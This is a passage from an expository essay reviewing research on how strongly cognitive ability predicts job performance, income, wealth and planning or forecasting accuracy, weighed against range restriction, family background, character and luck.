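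Hunter's correction therefore looks too large, but Ones and Viswesvaran seem right that some correction is needed. The formula raises the newer average of 0.31 to about 0.35 if the ratio is 0.86, and to 0.44 if it is Hunter's 0.67, which is still below 0.51. Part of the remaining difference may come from the mix of jobs, since Kulikowski notes that the 0.51 was for jobs of medium complexity, while the newer average covers all kinds. Hunter, Schmidt and Le also argued in 2006 that the usual formula corrects too little when employers have selected on something other than the test, and that earlier estimates were about 25 percent too low.

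### Why newer studies give 0.22

Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023) gathered studies from this century in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*. Across 153 samples and 40,740 people, the raw correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.16. They corrected all the studies for errors in the performance ratings, and corrected for range restriction in those that tested people first and measured their performance later. This raised the correlation to 0.22. In older studies, the raw correlation was 0.24 and the corrected correlation was 0.31, so most of the drop from 0.31 to 0.22 was already present in the raw correlations.

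Ones and Viswesvaran, who had seen an early version of this work, suspected that the sample was biased. By 2000 psychologists widely accepted that ability tests predict performance, so later researchers may have included them mainly to show that a new test improved the prediction. Sackett and colleagues checked this by comparing studies that found an improvement, studies that looked for one and did not find it, and studies that did not look. The correlations did not differ between these groups.

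Education may explain part of the decline in the correlation between ability and job performance. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that applicants for a given occupation had become more alike in ability. They attribute this to rising education and to employers using degrees as a stand-in for ability. In their most extreme comparison, ability accounted for 42.3 percent of the variation in performance in the older, corrected data (a correlation of about 0.65) and 2.6 percent in recent data (about 0.16).

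If they are right, much of the selection now happens before anyone applies, and a correction that adjusts only for selection among applicants leaves that out. This suits an employer, who only has to choose among applicants, but the dispute over intelligence also concerns people who never qualify to apply. Nobody has a good estimate of the correlation in the general population. As a rough guide, if applicants varied only 60 percent as much as the general population, a correlation of 0.22 among applicants would become 0.35 in the general population.

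The choice of outcome may matter more than any of these corrections. Cucina and Hayes used older data to compare supervisors' ratings with hands-on tests, in which someone scores workers as they do parts of the job. Ability correlated at 0.27 with the ratings and 0.49 with the hands-on scores, neither corrected for range restriction. One objection is that hands-on tests measure what people can do when they try their hardest, not what they usually do. That is a serious drawback for an employer, but it matters less when the question is what ability makes possible, and the ratings probably understate ability's effect on that.

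The argument was still going on in 2025, when several of the critics co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues). The two camps remain far apart. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a 2026 meta-analysis of a different kind of test, left 100 correlations uncorrected and noted that one camp would raise them by up to 30 percent and the other by 30 to more than 70 percent.

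### What the figures mean for two workers

A correlation of 0.31 is hard to picture. Sackett and colleagues favour presenting such results as probabilities, and a simple formula does this. Pick two workers at random. If ability and performance both follow bell curves and are related by a straight line, the chance that the abler worker also performs better is

0.5 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of zero gives a chance of one half, like a coin toss, and a correlation of 1 gives certainty. In the earlier example, the fall from 0.8 to 0.37 would cut the chance from about 80 in 100 to 62.

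Two random people are often close in ability, which lowers the chance. The last column of the table therefore gives the chance for two workers three standard deviations apart in ability, under the same assumptions.

| Estimate | Correlation | Two random workers | Two workers three SDs apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 67 in 100 | 90 in 100 |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 60 in 100 | 76 in 100 |
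| Sackett and colleagues, 2023 | 0.22 | 57 in 100 | 68 in 100 |

The three estimates are disputed, but they differ less for random pairs than for the large gap. Under all three, the abler worker in a random pair usually does better, but often does not. With the large gap, the abler worker would do worse in about one comparison in ten on the oldest estimate and nearly one in three on the newest. These chances are for performance corrected for rating errors, and the abler worker would come out ahead slightly less often in supervisors' actual ratings.

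### What range restriction can settle

Inference A often starts from weak correlations in selected groups, and range restriction is a good objection to that evidence. Ability can be a strong cause of success and still correlate only weakly with it among people of similar ability, as in the example where the correlation fell from 0.8 to 0.37.

The reply does not show that ability is a strong cause. A correlation of 0.37 could equally come from an unselected population in which ability accounts for only 14 percent of the variation. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how narrow the group is. In the job studies, the best estimates of the workers' spread in ability are 86 to 94 percent of the applicants', so selection at hiring lowers the correlation only slightly. Restriction is an even weaker explanation for Zagorsky's correlation of 0.30 with income, which came from a broad national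 survey. Correcting for restriction also does not show whether ability caused the success or something else, such as family background, raised both.

Supporters of Inference B sometimes make a bolder argument, that all of humanity is a narrow group compared with the minds that could exist. For a population ten times as varied as the one in the job studies, the formula would raise the correlation from 0.31 to 0.96. But the formula assumes that the relationship stays linear far beyond anyone in the data, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

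## Comparing ability with background, character, position and luck

Even at a correlation of 0.51, the highest estimate in the hiring debate, ability leaves 74 percent of the variation in job performance unexplained. A factor can account for most of the differences between people simply because people differ a lot in it, so this figure does not show that family, character, connections and luck are stronger causes than ability.

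### Share of the differences and power per unit

Suppose a company's output equals the money invested in it times the founder's skill, where skill means output per dollar. Doubling either one doubles the output. Now suppose that most founders are within about 20 percent of the typical skill, while their funds range from a few thousand dollars to several million. Money will then account for about 99 percent of the variation in output (measured in logarithms) and skill for about 1 percent. But a founder with ten times the typical skill would still produce as much as a founder with typical skill and ten times the money.

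More generally, if several unrelated causes add up to an outcome, the share of the variation that comes from ability is

share = b²s²/V,

where b is the slope, s is the standard deviation of ability and V is the variance of the outcome. The share can be small because the slope is shallow, because people are similar in ability, or because other causes make V large. The effect of a gap of size D in ability is just b times D, if the slope holds that far. It depends on neither s nor V.

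The claim that other factors dominate is usually about their share of the variation in outcomes. *The Dominance of Environment over Entity's Capabilities* (2026) is unusually explicit about this. It derives the dominance of environment from the premise that environments vary far more than capabilities do, with both measured in logarithms. It also cites a finding that country of residence and position in that country's income distribution explain more than half of global income inequality. In a study of Sweden alone, country of residence would explain nothing, although moving to a poor country would still lower a Swede's income by just as much. A share describes a particular population, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if someone far outside that population's range of ability appeared.

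The effects of one unit of each factor are hard to compare, because nobody can say how many dollars of inheritance equal one IQ point. Researchers usually compare the effect of one standard deviation of each factor instead. But a standard deviation measures how much people differ, so these standardised effects depend on that variation as well as on the effect of each unit.

### Ability beside parents and school grades

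In *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, Strenze (2015) reprints a 2007 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) that compared several predictors of success. It drew on 85 data sets. Of these, 49 had test scores, and most of those 49 came from the United States. All the studies measured the predictors before success. Strenze corrected the correlations for measurement error but not for range restriction. Instead, he left out samples limited to students, graduates, a single employer or a single occupation.

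| Predictor | Education | Occupation | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Index of parents' status | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Father's education | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Parents' income | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| School grades | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Ability correlated slightly more strongly with occupation (0.45) and income (0.23) in the studies that tested people before age 19 and recorded their success after 29. The correlation with income rose from near zero among people in their early twenties to 0.31 among those in their late thirties, presumably in part because able people spend longer in education before they start earning.

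Ability is neither a much stronger nor a much weaker predictor than the others in the table. Strenze also compared ability with the index of parents' status within the same samples, which removes differences between studies. For occupation, 7 of 14 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and ability was the stronger predictor in all 7. For income, 5 of 12 differences were significant, and ability was the stronger predictor in only 2 of those. Nothing predicted income well. Even education, the best predictor in a wider list Strenze compiled, correlated with it at only 0.29.

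Some critics of intelligence testing argue that scores predict success only because prosperous parents raise both their children's scores and their children's chances of success. Strenze replied that parental status should then predict success better than the scores do. In the simplest version of the critics' theory, the correlation between scores and success equals the correlation between scores and parental status multiplied by the correlation between parental status and success, so it must be smaller than either. The table does not show this pattern. This is a good answer if parental status means education, occupation and income, but families also help and harm children in other ways. Strenze mentioned neighbourhoods, the number of siblings and divorce, and conceded that the analysis may understate the effect of social background.

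### How controlling for education can hide ability

*Occupational Success Across the Lifespan* (2025) used data on 4,387 Germans followed from about age 12 to about 40. It compared the effects of childhood ability and social background, meaning the parents' education and occupations. When people started work, each extra standard deviation of ability went with 13 percent more pay, or about 200 euros a month on an average of 1,540. The standardised effect on pay was 0.21 for ability and 0.12 for background. The figures at age 30 were similar, but at 40 only background had a statistically significant effect on pay. Ability had the larger effect on occupational status at all three ages, at about 0.4 compared with about 0.25 for background.

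When the researchers added education to the model, the effect of ability on pay disappeared. Ability may still have raised pay through education. It strongly predicted how long people stayed in education, with an effect of 0.54, and years of education had an effect of 0.24 on starting pay. Multiplying the two gives 0.13, so if these effects are causal, more than half of ability's original effect of 0.21 came through years of education alone.

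Holding education constant can hide ability's effect, just as adjusting for a basketball player's college record can hide the effect of his arm span. Doing so makes sense for testing whether ability still helps among people with the same education, but not for measuring how much it helps altogether. The German result may also partly reflect Germany's very specific vocational certificates, and the researchers expect education to explain less of ability's effect in countries such as the United States and Britain.

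Education depends on family money as well as ability. Two equally able children may leave school at different ages because only one family can afford to wait for a wage. Schooling may also raise test scores. Strenze found that scores from ages 3 to 10 correlated at 0.42 with eventual education, and scores from ages 19 to 23 at 0.61. The later scores may partly reflect schooling, although Strenze pointed out that genetic influence on scores may also grow with age.

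Parental status is hard to account for, for a similar reason. Parents with good jobs can pay for tutors and introduce their children to employers, but they may also have got those jobs partly through their own ability, which their children may inherit. Strenze reported a rough consensus that genes account for about half of the variation in test scores. Controlling for parental status can therefore remove part of ability's effect, but leaving it out counts some of the family's help as an effect of ability.

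The same goes for position. In the German data, status at 30 was the best predictor of status at 40, with a standardised effect of 0.79, and earlier pay was the best predictor of later pay. After the researchers held earlier pay, earlier status and education constant, childhood ability had no separate effect on later status or pay. But if somebody's ability wins them a promotion at 28, this method counts their success at 40 as an effect of position. Position surely helps people keep and extend what they have, and a study of this kind can't show how much of that help they owe to ability.

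An estimate of the total effect of ability is therefore better if it controls for things that came before ability, such as the parents' circumstances, but not for later degrees and jobs. Its accuracy still depends on how well those earlier things are measured.

### Character and wealth

Single personality traits correlate only weakly with income in Strenze's list, at 0.07 for conscientiousness, 0.10 for extroversion and −0.12 for neuroticism. Swedish evidence suggests that character matters much more. The Swedish military tested conscripts' ability and also had psychologists interview them and rate their social maturity, psychological energy, intensity and emotional stability. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, report that earlier researchers using these ratings found character about as important as cognitive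 ability for earnings, and more important among low earners and for having a job at all. Later work found that the reward for character had grown relative to that for cognitive ability. The Swedish results may differ from Strenze's partly because the interview rating combined several traits, while each of his correlations is for one trait.

The Swedish study mainly examined income from capital, meaning interest, dividends and gains from selling assets. Bastani and colleagues linked the test scores of men born between 1951 and 1975 to their tax records for 2005 to 2007. With scores on a standardised scale, the slope was about 0.2 for the logarithm of earnings and almost 0.6 for the logarithm of capital income. If one unit on that scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, men who scored one unit higher had about 22 percent more earnings and roughly 80 percent more capital income. Each slope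 leaves out men who had no income of that type. In these results, cognitive ability was much more important than character.

Holding education constant halved both slopes, but this is hard to interpret for the reason just given. Controls for savings and inheritance are more informative because they test whether able men just had more money to invest. Controlling for earlier savings changed the slope for capital income only slightly, and controlling for inheritances, which the researchers could observe for some of the men, made no difference. When the researchers compared brothers, who share their parents and much of their upbringing, the slope for capital income was still more than twice the slope for earnings. Able men also earned higher returns on their wealth.

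The Swedish result is surprising because Zagorsky found no link between IQ and wealth among Americans, but the Swedish study measured capital income, not wealth. A house that rises in value adds to its owner's wealth every year, for example, but produces no taxable gain until the owner sells it. Capital income is also more unequal than earnings, so a steeper slope does not guarantee that ability explains a larger share of the differences.

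Inheritance seems to explain only a small part of who gets rich. Black, Devereux and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does Wealth Come From?*, found that inheritances and gifts were not an important source of wealth in Norway, even at the top. Pay mattered most for everyone except the richest 1 percent, for whom capital income and gains on financial assets became important. But parents' wealth did influence their children's wealth. Rich parents must therefore help in ways other than giving money, or pass on traits that help, and data on the sources of wealth cannot separate these two explanations.

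### What "unexplained" includes

Writers often attribute to luck whatever their measurements don't explain. Scientific American's *The Role of Luck in Life Success*, for example, starts from the variance in success that psychological traits don't explain and argues that luck matters more than people realise. Fortune (2023) quotes researchers who studied the highest-paid Swedes and thought extreme success was "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability". They may be right, but finding a weak link between ability and success doesn't measure how much luck matters.

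Some of the unexplained variation is measurement error. When people report their income twice, a few months apart, the average correlation between the two reports is only 0.83, according to Strenze. If the errors are random, about 17 percent of the variation in a single report is noise. Some of the unexplained variation also comes from real causes that the model omits. The German study mentions differences in pay between fields, parental leave and discrimination. A gifted mathematician's low salary would weaken the correlation between ability and income even if it came from choosing to teach in a village school rather than from bad luck.

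Measuring luck directly would require running history several times from the same starting point and seeing how often the results differed. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this with pop songs. On their website, later known as Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random into eight separate worlds and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

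Different songs became hits in different worlds, and success was more unequal in these worlds than among participants who chose independently. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity instead of placing them randomly on the page. Since the songs and starting conditions were identical and the participants were alike on average, the differences must have come from early choices that later participants followed. Early success can lead to more success in this way even when it was accidental, a process known as cumulative advantage.

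Quality still mattered. The researchers measured it by a song's popularity among the people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. This fits the second premise of Inference B, that other advantages decide between closely matched sides, although the gaps here were in songs' appeal, not people's intelligence. The researchers also expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where critics and advertising play a part, so luck may matter more there than it did on the website.

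Careers offer a natural experiment when one person barely wins something and another barely misses it. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) cites a study in which scientists who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much further funding as those who narrowly lost. The two groups were presumably almost equally good, so most of the later gap probably came from the first award. The same paper describes a model in which the impact of each scientific work is luck multiplied by a personal factor that stays the same throughout a career. The model reproduced the pattern of impact in about 2,900 physicists' careers. It leaves a large role for the person, but a critic has argued that the personal factor reflects promotion more than the quality of the work.

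### What simulations of talent and luck assume

A well-known computer simulation in *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) seems to show that luck matters more than talent. Each of 1,000 simulated people started with 10 units of capital and a fixed talent between 0 and 1, drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 40 simulated years, 500 events moved at random among them, half lucky and half unlucky. An unlucky event halved the capital of anyone it touched, while a lucky event doubled it, but only with a probability equal to the person's talent.

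In a typical run, a fifth of the people ended up with 80 percent of the capital. The richest person had 2,560 units and a talent of 0.61, barely above average. The most talented person, at 0.89, finished with less than one unit. Out of 100 runs, the richest person had a talent above 0.8 in only 3.

These results depend heavily on the model's rules. Talent cannot help anyone find opportunities or avoid disasters, and even having an original idea counts as a lucky event. Talent also varies little compared with luck. Each lucky event multiplies a person's capital by 1 + T on average, where T is their talent. Ten lucky events, the most that anyone had in the typical run, would therefore multiply an average person's capital by about 110 (1.6^10). For someone with a talent of 0.8, which is two standard deviations above average, the figure is about 357 (1.8^10), or roughly three times as much. Even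 perfect talent would give only about nine times as much as average talent, because the rules cap talent at 1. Because of this cap, the model cannot be used to estimate the effect of a much larger gap in talent.

Talent still improved people's chances of coming top in the simulation. People with a talent above 0.8 made up less than 3 percent of the simulated population, so they could not have come top often without an enormous advantage. Pluchino and colleagues also ran the simulation 10,000 times, and the winners' talents followed a bell curve with an average of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Dividing this curve by the curve for the whole population gives the relative chance of coming top at each level of talent. The chance rises with talent up to about 0.95, and someone at 0.8 is about three times as likely to come top as someone at 0.6. As Pluchino and colleagues explain, most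 winners have middling talent because most people do.

The extreme inequality comes mainly from repeated doubling. *On the origins of extreme wealth inequality* (Challet, Pluchino and Biondo, 2019) removed the unlucky events and got the same very large inequality. If real careers also work by multiplication, a small, lasting advantage of any kind could grow very large. An advantage in ability could do so as easily as one in luck, provided the ability helps at every step.

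The economist Robert Frank simulated a simpler contest in which skill counts for 98 percent of the score and luck for 2 percent. According to Financial Advisor, the most skilled of 1,000 contestants won only 22 percent of the time, and the most skilled of 100,000 only 6 percent. Skill explains nearly all the differences in score, but in a large field many rivals are almost as skilled as the best contestant, and one of them is likely to be lucky enough to win. But if skill and luck are both scored from 0 to 100, luck can add at most 2 points, so a contestant who was 3 points more skilled than everyone else would win every time.

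## Checking the effect on planning and foresight

A small advantage can grow large if it helps at each of the many steps in a plan. Piper's argument about parents and young children depends on this kind of advantage. Simple arithmetic suggests that looking further ahead takes enormously more thinking, but also that a slight improvement in reliability can make much longer plans workable.

### Why looking further ahead is so expensive

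Suppose a planner has b options at each step. There are b² possible sequences of two steps and b^d possible sequences of d steps, so someone who can examine N sequences can look

d = log N / log b

steps ahead. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves. At b = 30, twice as much thinking adds only 0.2 of a step, because log 2 / log 30 is about 0.2. A thousand times as much thinking adds two steps. If planning consisted only of this kind of search, even a very large advantage in speed would buy little foresight.

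In practice, people consider only some of their options when they plan. Suppose an experienced player can tell at a glance that only 3 of the 30 moves at each turn are worth considering. By examining 27,000 sequences, this player could look nine steps ahead instead of three. A player who considered all 30 moves would have to examine 729 million times as many sequences to look that far ahead. Knowing what to ignore therefore helps far more than thinking faster, as long as the ignored moves seldom include the best one.

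*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites classic studies in which top chess players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average and about 7 to 9 at most, although another study put the average for grandmasters at 13.8. There are more than 24 million sequences of just five moves, so strong players must be ignoring nearly all of them.

The formula gives depth, not the chance of winning. Two extra steps can decide the game if they reveal a trap, but they don't help if nothing important happens in them.

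### Why small differences in reliability add up

Suppose a plan fails if any step goes wrong, as in the earlier hundred-step example. If someone gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, they complete all n steps with probability p^n.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
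| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The 99 percent and 99.9 percent planners perform almost equally well on a single step. Over 100 steps, the 99.9 percent planner succeeds more than twice as often, and over 1,000 steps it is the only one with any real chance of success. The 99 percent planner has an even chance of completing a plan of about 69 steps, and the 99.9 percent planner has an even chance of completing one of about 693. Making a tenth as many errors therefore lets a planner complete plans ten times as long with the same chance of success, whereas ten times as much thinking adds only 0.7 of a step to the chess player's search.

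Inference B depends on small advantages building on one another in this way. But the calculation assumes that nobody repairs mistakes. If the 99 percent planner fixes nine mistakes out of ten, they do as well as a 99.9 percent planner who fixes none. Most human projects allow a lot of repair. For example, a builder can redo a wall, and a company can withdraw a bad product. Researchers have also mostly tested single judgments and short puzzles, not plans with hundreds of dependent steps, so there is little direct evidence of how strongly errors compound in practice.

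### Judging the chance of living to 85

Most plans rest on judgments about how likely things are. In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations*, Dawson (2025) tested whether more intelligent people make these judgments more accurately, using 3,946 people over 50 in England. Several times between 2002 and 2019, interviewers asked them to rate from 0 to 100 their chances of living to a certain age, which depended on their current age. According to *Anticipated Survival and Health Behaviours in Older English Adults*, which used the same survey, people aged 65 or under rated their chances of reaching 75, and people aged 70 to 74 rated their chances of reaching 85.

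Dawson compared the answers with official life tables, allowing for differences in health, lifestyle and genetic longevity. He measured IQ with memory, number and language tasks. People in the lowest 2.5 percent for IQ made errors more than twice as large as those in the top 2.5 percent, according to the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025). The lower-scoring group's answers also varied more from one interview to the next. Dawson told Dolan (2025), in *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*, that this group erred more in both directions, although he had expected them to be too optimistic.

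A link like this could arise because something else, such as a comfortable childhood, improves both test scores and judgment. Dawson tried to rule this out with a method called Mendelian randomization. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, and nothing that happens to a person later can change which variants they inherited. Researchers have identified many variants that are each linked to a tiny difference in IQ, and they combine these differences into one number, called a polygenic score. Dawson used this score to predict each person's IQ and found that higher predicted IQ went with smaller errors.

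The method works only if the variants affect people's errors solely through IQ, but they might also influence patience or how long people stay in school. Genes are also shuffled randomly only within a family. Parents who carry the variants may bring up their children differently, so a child's score can reflect the home as well as the child's own biology. Dawson held education, wealth and the parents' education and occupation constant in some of the analyses, and the genetic estimate barely changed. This makes ability a likely but unproven cause.

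The size of the effect is less certain. Dolan reports that each extra standard deviation of IQ went with errors nearly 20 percent smaller. That matches Dawson's genetic estimates, but Dawson found a reduction of only about 10 percent when he used people's test scores directly. The top and bottom groups are at least about four standard deviations apart. Over four standard deviations, a 20 percent reduction per standard deviation makes the bottom group's errors 2.4 times as large as the top group's, and a 10 percent reduction makes them 1.5 times as large. The twofold gap therefore seems to depend on the genetic estimate. That estimate could be more accurate, because measurement error in test scores weakens the direct link, or too high, because the genes also act in other ways.

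Another difficulty is that abler people live longer. In *Childhood IQ and survival to 79*, a study of Scots who took an intelligence test at 11, about 45 percent of the lowest-scoring fifth were alive at 79, compared with 65 percent of the highest-scoring fifth. So a low scorer who expects to die earlier than the life tables predict may be right. Dawson's adjustments for health and lifestyle deal with part of this problem. Shorter lives also can't explain why low scorers were often too optimistic, or why their answers were less consistent.

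A companion study by Dawson, *Looking on the (B)right side of life* (2023), compared people's expectations about their finances with what happened over the following year. People with the highest cognitive ability were 22 percent more likely to be realistic than people with the lowest, and 53 percent more likely to be too pessimistic. So the groups differed in the direction of their errors as well as in accuracy.

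Accurate expectations also help people only if they act on them. Dawson told Dolan about early results in which high-IQ people who expected to live longer saved more for retirement, while low-IQ people's savings were unrelated to how long they expected to live. If these results hold up, differences in planning could be larger than differences in foresight.

### How far ahead people look

Eluchans and colleagues tested how people adjust the depth of their plans. Players of a phone game had 60 seconds to draw a path through a grid that collected every gem without visiting any point twice. They could solve some of the 90 puzzles by always heading for the nearest gem. In others this led to a dead end, and the player had to plan a route through as many as eight gems before setting off. The researchers wrote eight versions of a planning program, each looking a different number of gems ahead, from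 one to eight. They then checked which version best matched the players' paths up to the first time they turned back.

The program that looked just as far ahead as the puzzle required matched the players best. People apparently put in only as much effort as the puzzle called for, although they failed more often when it needed a deeper plan. This finding describes the players as a group, and only the more persistent ones, since the analysis included just the 65 of 160 sign-ups who attempted at least 80 puzzles. Still, the result suggests caution about everyday comparisons, because an able person who plans no further ahead than others may be in a situation that doesn't require it.

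People look far fewer steps ahead in unfamiliar games. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 121 variants of tic-tac-toe with different boards and rules. In one experiment, 302 people played some of these games against each other, playing each game only once. The researchers compared the players' moves with those of three models. One moved at random, one looked a single step ahead for ways to build its own line or block its opponent's, and one looked about five steps ahead and evaluated positions in a more sophisticated way.

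The one-step model explained the moves best in 37 of 41 games and for 259 of the 302 players. The five-step model came closer late in the game, when fewer moves remained to consider. It also had to evaluate about 500 times as many positions, so a newcomer has good reason not to plan that way. When other volunteers judged how fair a game would be before playing it, their answers fitted a model that simulated only about six games.

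Neither experiment set out to compare more and less intelligent people. But if most people look about one step ahead in a new game, they are close together when measured in steps of look-ahead, a real unit that the line from the village idiot to Einstein lacks. A planner that looked five steps ahead in every unfamiliar situation would be unlike nearly everyone in the study. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the finding may not extend beyond games about making lines.

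### Thinking about what an opponent thinks

A plan against an opponent also has to allow for the opponent's plans. *Learning in Interactive Decision-Making* (Zonca, Del Mauro and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 230 university students playing against a computer that always made the theoretically correct move. Each side chose one of three options, and a table showed what each combination of choices would pay.

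In the one-step games, one of the student's options paid best whatever the computer did. In the two-step games, the computer had such an option, and the student had to spot it and respond to it. The three-step games were harder. One of the student's options was always worse than another, and the computer assumed the student wouldn't choose it. The computer had a clear best option only under that assumption, and the student had to work all this out before responding.

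The researchers divided the students by their scores on a test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an answer that seems obvious. In a well-known question from such tests, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Scores on these tests correlate with intelligence but also reflect thinking style and skill with numbers.

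| Correct choices | Less reflective | More reflective |
|---|---|---|
| One-step games | 74% | 78% |
| Two-step games | 50% | 66% |
| Three-step games | 25% | 20% |
| Three-step games, after practising them with feedback | 33% | 77% |

The more reflective students were clearly better at two-step games but slightly worse at three-step games, where guessing would have given 33 percent. People who score below chance are usually following a method that leads to a wrong answer. These students may have been using two-step reasoning, acting as if the computer expected them to choose any of the three options. The effect of practice supports this explanation. After more reflective students had practised two-step games with feedback, which would have strengthened their two-step reasoning, their success in three-step games fell from 24 percent to 11.

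Feedback on three-step games had the opposite effect. The more reflective students who received it improved from 19 percent to 77 percent, while the less reflective ones improved only from 24 percent to 33 percent. The more reflective students also improved at three-step games, from 19 percent to 61 percent, after practising one-step games with feedback, presumably because they learned to look for options that are always worse than another. Students who practised without feedback did not improve. Working memory, the ability to hold and update information in mind, made no difference to how much people learned.

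So the abler students' advantage depended on what they had been able to learn. Before feedback it was moderate in two-step games and absent in three-step games, and after feedback it was very large. Because the study compared two broad groups, it can't show whether the benefit of a higher score changes sharply at some threshold. It suggests that someone planning for a new kind of contest may gain nothing from being cleverer until they start to see results.

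### What chess shows about ability and practice

Strong chess players are good planners away from the board too. In *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (2025), Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić compared 25 highly rated Argentine players, including seven grandmasters, with 25 psychology students. In one task, participants had to work out a series of moves to rearrange balls on pegs into a target pattern. The chess players solved 98 percent of the problems and the students 72 percent. On a cognitive reflection test, the chess players got 69 percent correct and the students 25 percent.

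The comparison can't show whether chess trained these skills or whether people who already had them were more likely to take up chess and succeed at it. Campitelli and colleagues cite one review in which chess players' advantage in abstract reasoning corresponded to a correlation of only 0.19, and another in which chess lessons gave pupils small gains in school subjects. A gap as wide as 98 to 72 percent probably reflects how closely the task resembles chess. An earlier study that limited thinking time found no difference between players and non-players on the same task.

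Much of chess skill seems to consist of knowing which moves to consider. Campitelli and colleagues describe a theory in which players memorize many familiar arrangements of pieces, each linked to typical moves. This would greatly reduce the number of options a player has to consider, which is the most effective way to look further ahead. The ability to narrow the options this way comes mainly from experience. Stronger players do tend to search deeper in difficult positions, and one grandmaster looked 20 moves ahead for each side. However, a famous early study that used a single, fairly simple position found no difference in depth.

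Stronger players also make better use of their thinking time. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million online games. They used a chess program to estimate how much a deep search would improve on a shallow one in each position. Players thought longer where the deep search helped more, and this pattern was stronger among better players. The search formula treats all thinking as equally useful, but a good player spends little time on positions where the first idea is good enough. Practice may account for much of this skill, though.

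### What forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence on foresight about the wider world comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Teams estimated the chances of political and economic events, such as North Korea testing a nuclear device by a certain date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and experimented with ways to make their forecasts more accurate.

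*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 of these volunteers, who answered up to 199 questions over two years. The tournament used Brier scores, which add up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 75 percent chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. The volunteers averaged 0.30, compared with 0.53 for giving every outcome an equal chance.

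Forecasting accuracy correlated at 0.23 with scores on a short test of abstract reasoning, 0.22 with political knowledge, 0.17 with training in probability and 0.30 with working in a team. People who took longer over their forecasts and updated them more often also did better. The volunteers all had degrees and outscored first-year students at the University of Toronto on the reasoning test, so a narrow range of ability may have weakened the correlation between ability and accuracy.

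The researchers assigned training and teams at random, so those two effects are good evidence of cause, but they could only observe intelligence. If about half the volunteers had the training, a correlation of 0.17 means it improved accuracy by roughly a third of a standard deviation. Volunteers who differed by one standard deviation on the reasoning test differed in accuracy by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. So within this group, the gain from training was about as large as the accuracy gap between volunteers one and a half standard deviations apart in reasoning ability. The training took only an hour, and its effects lasted at least a year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

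The correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy also declined over time, from 0.22 for the first 50 questions to 0.10 for the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had suggested that a fall like this would mean practice was making up for differences in ability. The later questions might instead have been harder to predict, but accuracy still wasn't just luck, because throughout the two years the 100 volunteers who did best on the first 25 questions stayed well ahead of the 100 who did worst.

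Practice therefore narrowed the gap in the tournament, although feedback had widened it in the strategic games. One possible reason is that each three-step game had an exact solution, which a reflective student could work out from a few immediate results. The political questions stayed open for 109 days on average and had no solution in common, so reading the news and revising forecasts may have mattered more than quick reasoning.

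Each year the project moved the most accurate 2 percent of its volunteers into elite teams and called them superforecasters. They predicted events 300 days away more accurately than ordinary volunteers predicted events 100 days away, and about 70 percent kept their status from one year to the next. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) attributes their success to cognitive ability, task-specific skills, motivation and stimulating teams, and calls them "partly discovered and partly created".

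AI Impacts reports that the project's combined forecasts also beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts by 25 to 30 percent, even though the analysts had access to classified information. This is a rare case in which better judgment outweighed better information. But selection, training, teamwork and statistics all contributed, so we can't credit the result to intelligence alone.

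### Where unpredictability limits every planner

Philip Tetlock, who led the project with Barbara Mellers, had found in earlier research that experts' forecasts were little better than chance for events five years away. He attributed this to systems in which tiny differences have large effects later. If a small error in a forecaster's knowledge of the present doubled every month, knowing the present a thousand times more accurately would extend useful forecasts by only ten months. Enormous improvements in searching for chess moves likewise let a player see only a little further ahead.

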